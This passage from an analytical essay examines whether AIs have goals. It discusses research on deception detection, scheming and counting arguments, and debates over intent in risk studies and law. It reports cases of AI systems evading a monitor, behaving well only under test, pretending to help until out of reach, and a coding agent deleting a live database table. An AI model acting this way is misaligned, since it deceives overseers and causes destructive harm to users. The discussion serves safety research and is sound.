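Soares asks for more than a high score on one kind of task, since the pattern has to survive a wide range of obstacles, but the risk depends on which obstacles those are. Suppose the coding agent has found ways around a failed test, a missing file and an expired password, and then an engineer tells it to stop. The engineer is another obstacle if the agent wants the tests to pass, but the instruction is part of its goal if it wants to do what the engineers ask. Both attributions predict what it did about the file and the password, so that record gives no evidence for one over the other. An AI that wants things in Soares's sense is dangerous in this way only if it also persists when people try to intervene.

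The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a related objection. If an AI wants something only in the sense that, when prompted to get it, the AI proposes good strategies and adapts them to obstacles, then people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. But arguments about AI risk, he wrote, "rely pretty crucially" on people being unable to control what an AI wants or to test it. He thought it was a sleight of hand to define wanting so that anything that completes a long task has wants, and then to conclude that an AI with wants will undermine safety measures.

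This objection doesn't refute Soares's main claim, because an AI whose prompt determines what it wants still wants something. But the claim then doesn't show that the AI is dangerous. That requires a separate argument, either that the AI will come to want things its prompt doesn't specify or that people will write dangerous prompts.

It also matters which system has the wants. One reader of the essay suggested that a language model might show no worrying wants when observed alone, while a larger system that repeatedly prompts it for the next step towards a goal might show them. If so, a company that tested only the model could miss the persistence of the agent it sells. Abel and colleagues' point about boundaries therefore has a practical consequence, although in this case the company can sensibly draw the boundary around whatever it is going to release.

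### Hidden goals and deceptive intent

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind take the intentional stance, which defines goals by behaviour, but still treat hidden goals as a serious possibility in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Hidden goals might seem impossible to describe on such a definition, because an AI that pretended to share its developers' goals would score well for pursuing them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda define *strategic deception* as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome, and they say an agent without beliefs can't really mislead anyone.

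Dennett's account can describe an AI that is hiding its goal by considering what the AI would do as well as what it has done. Such an AI behaves one way in tests but would behave another way once it was confident that nobody could stop it. The whole pattern of its behavior, including what it would do in situations that haven't arisen, fits the hidden goal better than the one it displays.

A score that covers only the tests can't show whether an AI wants to help or is pretending to help until it is out of reach. The two descriptions predict the same test results, as do the two goals in CoinRun's training levels, so even 1,000 passed tests give no evidence for one over the other.

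An observer who first gave the pretence a probability of 1 per cent should still give it 1 per cent. To tell the two hypotheses apart, the observer needs a test for which they predict different results.

Smith and colleagues borrow a way of thinking about such tests from animal research. A stick insect's body fools predators without the insect doing anything. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the other players will think, and would act differently if they seemed likely to think something else. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays, is harder to classify. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it kept whining at an owner who obviously didn't believe it, that would suggest a habit.

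The same question applies to a language model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities. A monitoring program penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the other applicants more critically instead. It might have been planning to get round the monitor, or it might just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. A researcher could test this by telling the model that the monitor was gone. If the model had been planning, it would have less reason to be indirect, whereas a habit would probably persist.

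#### Why such tests are difficult with language models

To run a test like this, a researcher has to change what the model believes about its situation without changing anything else that matters. That is hard because language models often respond to a description of a situation by role-playing. Smith and colleagues discuss a prompt in which a model is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House. After a security breach, the president asks whether everything is safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that it was, but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. It may have been writing fiction, in which case it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

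Larger and newer models mostly rated prompts from this collection as unlikely to come from real use. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of such a prompt probably had, it often answered AI researcher or engineer. This is a problem for anyone looking for hidden goals, because an AI that recognises a test could behave well just for the test.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They suspect that Gemini had come to believe the claim. If so, it was mistaken rather than lying when it called itself Qwen.

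In another example, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help to build a biological weapon, and requested a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a deliberate attempt to mislead, and then explained what it was doing. Smith and colleagues think it was more likely to be compromising between refusing and following the format instruction, because a model trying to fool the user would not have explained itself.

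Some uncertainty about beliefs is harmless. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at work and says they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket, but we can still predict that they will need someone to let them in. Uncertainty matters more when one interpretation is that an AI is playing a part and another is that it will turn on its developers, because these lead to very different predictions.

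An account based on behaviour rules out one kind of hidden goal, the kind that would never affect what the system does in any situation. People who think goals are internal states could still insist that the AI has such a goal. But a goal like that poses no risk, so arguments about AI risk don't depend on it.

If observers have to wait for the bad behaviour, they lose the warning that an internal sign of deception could provide. But Smith and colleagues point out that checking a detector requires examples that researchers are confident are strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues don't think such examples exist yet. Deception may also have no single internal sign. A chess program can often attack by moving one piece out of another's way without having any component for that manoeuvre, because it finds each attack through a separate search. Deception might similarly occur without a component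 dedicated to it.

### Belrose and Pope on counting schemers

If tests can't separate helpful AIs from pretenders, we need another way to estimate how likely an AI is to be pretending. One suggestion is to count goals. An AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training in order to gain power later, whereas only a few goals would make it behave well sincerely. On this argument, we should expect training to produce a schemer because far more goals lead to scheming.

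Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that a similar argument would show that neural networks never learn anything useful. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both. Trained networks still often do well on new data, so training doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the training data.

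Belrose and Pope also objected to the argument's assumption about what goals are. Counting possible goals makes sense if an AI has a place inside it that holds a goal, and training could have put almost anything there. They instead thought of goals as descriptions of behaviour. On that view, there is no such place to fill, and the useful question is which behaviours training is likely to produce.

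They are right that the count proves very little. Suppose one observer lists a single sincere goal and 99 hidden ones, such as making paperclips or collecting stamps, and treats them all as equally likely. The probability of scheming is then 99 per cent. Another observer groups the 99 under one heading, "pretends to help for the sake of something else", and gets 50 per cent for the same AI. This is another way the verdict depends on the observer's list of hypotheses, as in Thorstad's problem with Dreamland.

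Tarsney also counts goals in a sense, since his agents have random utility functions. But he says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random. His results describe what follows if we know nothing about an AI's goals, whereas the argument for scheming needs a claim about what training does.

Belrose and Pope's view of goals does less to show that AIs are safe. An agent can do something unwanted without storing a goal in a separate place, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. If an AI would behave well until it could seize a server and then seize it, "it was only pretending" describes that behaviour well, and the harm is the same whether or not the AI has a separately stored goal. Someone who drops the word "goal" still has to say how likely training is to produce that behaviour. A definition can't help with that question, but experiments on training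 and knowledge of how networks generalise could.

### Experts disagree about "pursuing a goal"

The same disagreement appeared in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a *Delphi study* in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. Experts in a Delphi study answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons before revising their answers. One of the risks was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". On average, the experts who rated it thought it had about a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments did nothing new, and 9 per cent if they took practical and cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe could mean, for example, more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion.

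One expert denied that AI had goals of its own and said any harm would come from "human values imprinted into the model". Another replied that this relied on too rigid and human an idea of agency, and gave the example of a coding agent that had reportedly deleted a table from a company's live database. The agent was presumably following a checklist it had written to carry out the user's request, with deleting the table as one of the steps. The second expert chose to call this pursuing a goal, and said the same behaviour would cause mayhem in a database of airline passengers.

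Both experts could accept everything in that story and still disagree about whether the goal was the agent's own. That disagreement could affect the study's estimates, because someone who thinks AIs can't have their own goals might give this risk a low probability and count the deleted database under a different heading. Experts can assess the study's category of dangerous capabilities without settling what counts as an AI's own goal, because the category covers mass harm through misuse, misalignment or failure. They gave it a 21.5 per cent probability of causing a catastrophe if nothing new is done. The published exchange is between only two people, and nobody knows how many of the other experts interpreted the question in each way.

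The reason for the deletion matters more than whether the word "goal" applies to someone deciding whether to give the agent access to another database. If the agent deleted the tables because it treated old tables as clutter, it will probably delete others. If it mixed up two names, clearer names might be enough to prevent another deletion.

### Intent in law

Many laws depend on what someone intended, so courts can't easily avoid the word. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent is a tool for deciding when agreements are binding and who is to blame, and has never been a simple report of what is going on in someone's mind. Their main example from contract law is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case about a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement because of what his words and conduct would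 reasonably convey to the buyer.

That is close to an observer-relative account of intent in which the law specifies the observer. It also removes the need to find intentions in a machine. American law already allows electronic agents to form contracts that no human reviews at the time. Gervais and Nay explain that the intent comes from the decision to use the system for transactions.

The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, draws finer distinctions, separating purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. If a person had deleted the other team's file in Gray Swan's example, a court might ask whether they meant to harm the team, knew that the file was in use, ignored an obvious risk or should have checked. The deletion alone is consistent with all four, so courts infer the answer from the surrounding circumstances. This works fairly well for people because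 we have a good idea of what people usually know and want, but it is much harder with a language model, for the reasons Smith and colleagues give.

Gervais and Nay propose weighing several factors to decide when an AI's conduct should count as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They don't want courts to treat AIs as legal persons, and responsibility would stay with identifiable people and companies. They contrast their approach with that of the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who regard AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions. One strategy Ayres and Balkin describe is to hold whoever is responsible to a standard of reasonable behaviour. A court that did this could ask whether a reasonable company would have released an agent with a known tendency to delete other people's files, and the cheating rate would be useful evidence.

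#### Turning degrees of agency into thresholds

A regulator might prefer a number, such as a level of goal-directedness above which a company must keep a human supervisor. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) survey the many measures of "agenticness", the degree to which a system has the characteristics that people associate with agents. They divide it into five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Their aim is to make research easier to compare, but regulators would face the same disagreement over definitions that they describe. OpenAI defines agents by their ability to complete tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasises that a language model directs its own process and use of tools.

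One common measure in their survey scores how well an agent finds its way to a target:

score = average of S × (ℓ / max(p, ℓ))

S is 1 if the agent arrives and 0 if it doesn't, ℓ is the length of the shortest route, and p is the length of the route the agent took. In Orseau and colleagues' maze, the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon would score 1. The one that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, would score 36/66, or about 0.55. A law with a threshold of 0.8 would cover only the direct run. But the roundabout run gave much higher odds that the triangle was an agent, so a law with a threshold on those odds could cover only the roundabout run.

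Companies would also have an incentive to choose favourable variables. For example, the company behind the booking agent could stay below a threshold by recording only destinations and truthfully reporting a MEG of zero. To prevent this, the law would have to specify the candidate goals, the variables and the baseline for each kind of system.

Even then, it might regulate the wrong systems. A thermostat can have the highest possible MEG for keeping a room warm, while an agent that often gets distracted and deletes files could score quite low for the task it was given. A regulator worried about deleted files or ignored instructions to stop could limit how often either happens in agreed tests, without scoring the agent's goals.
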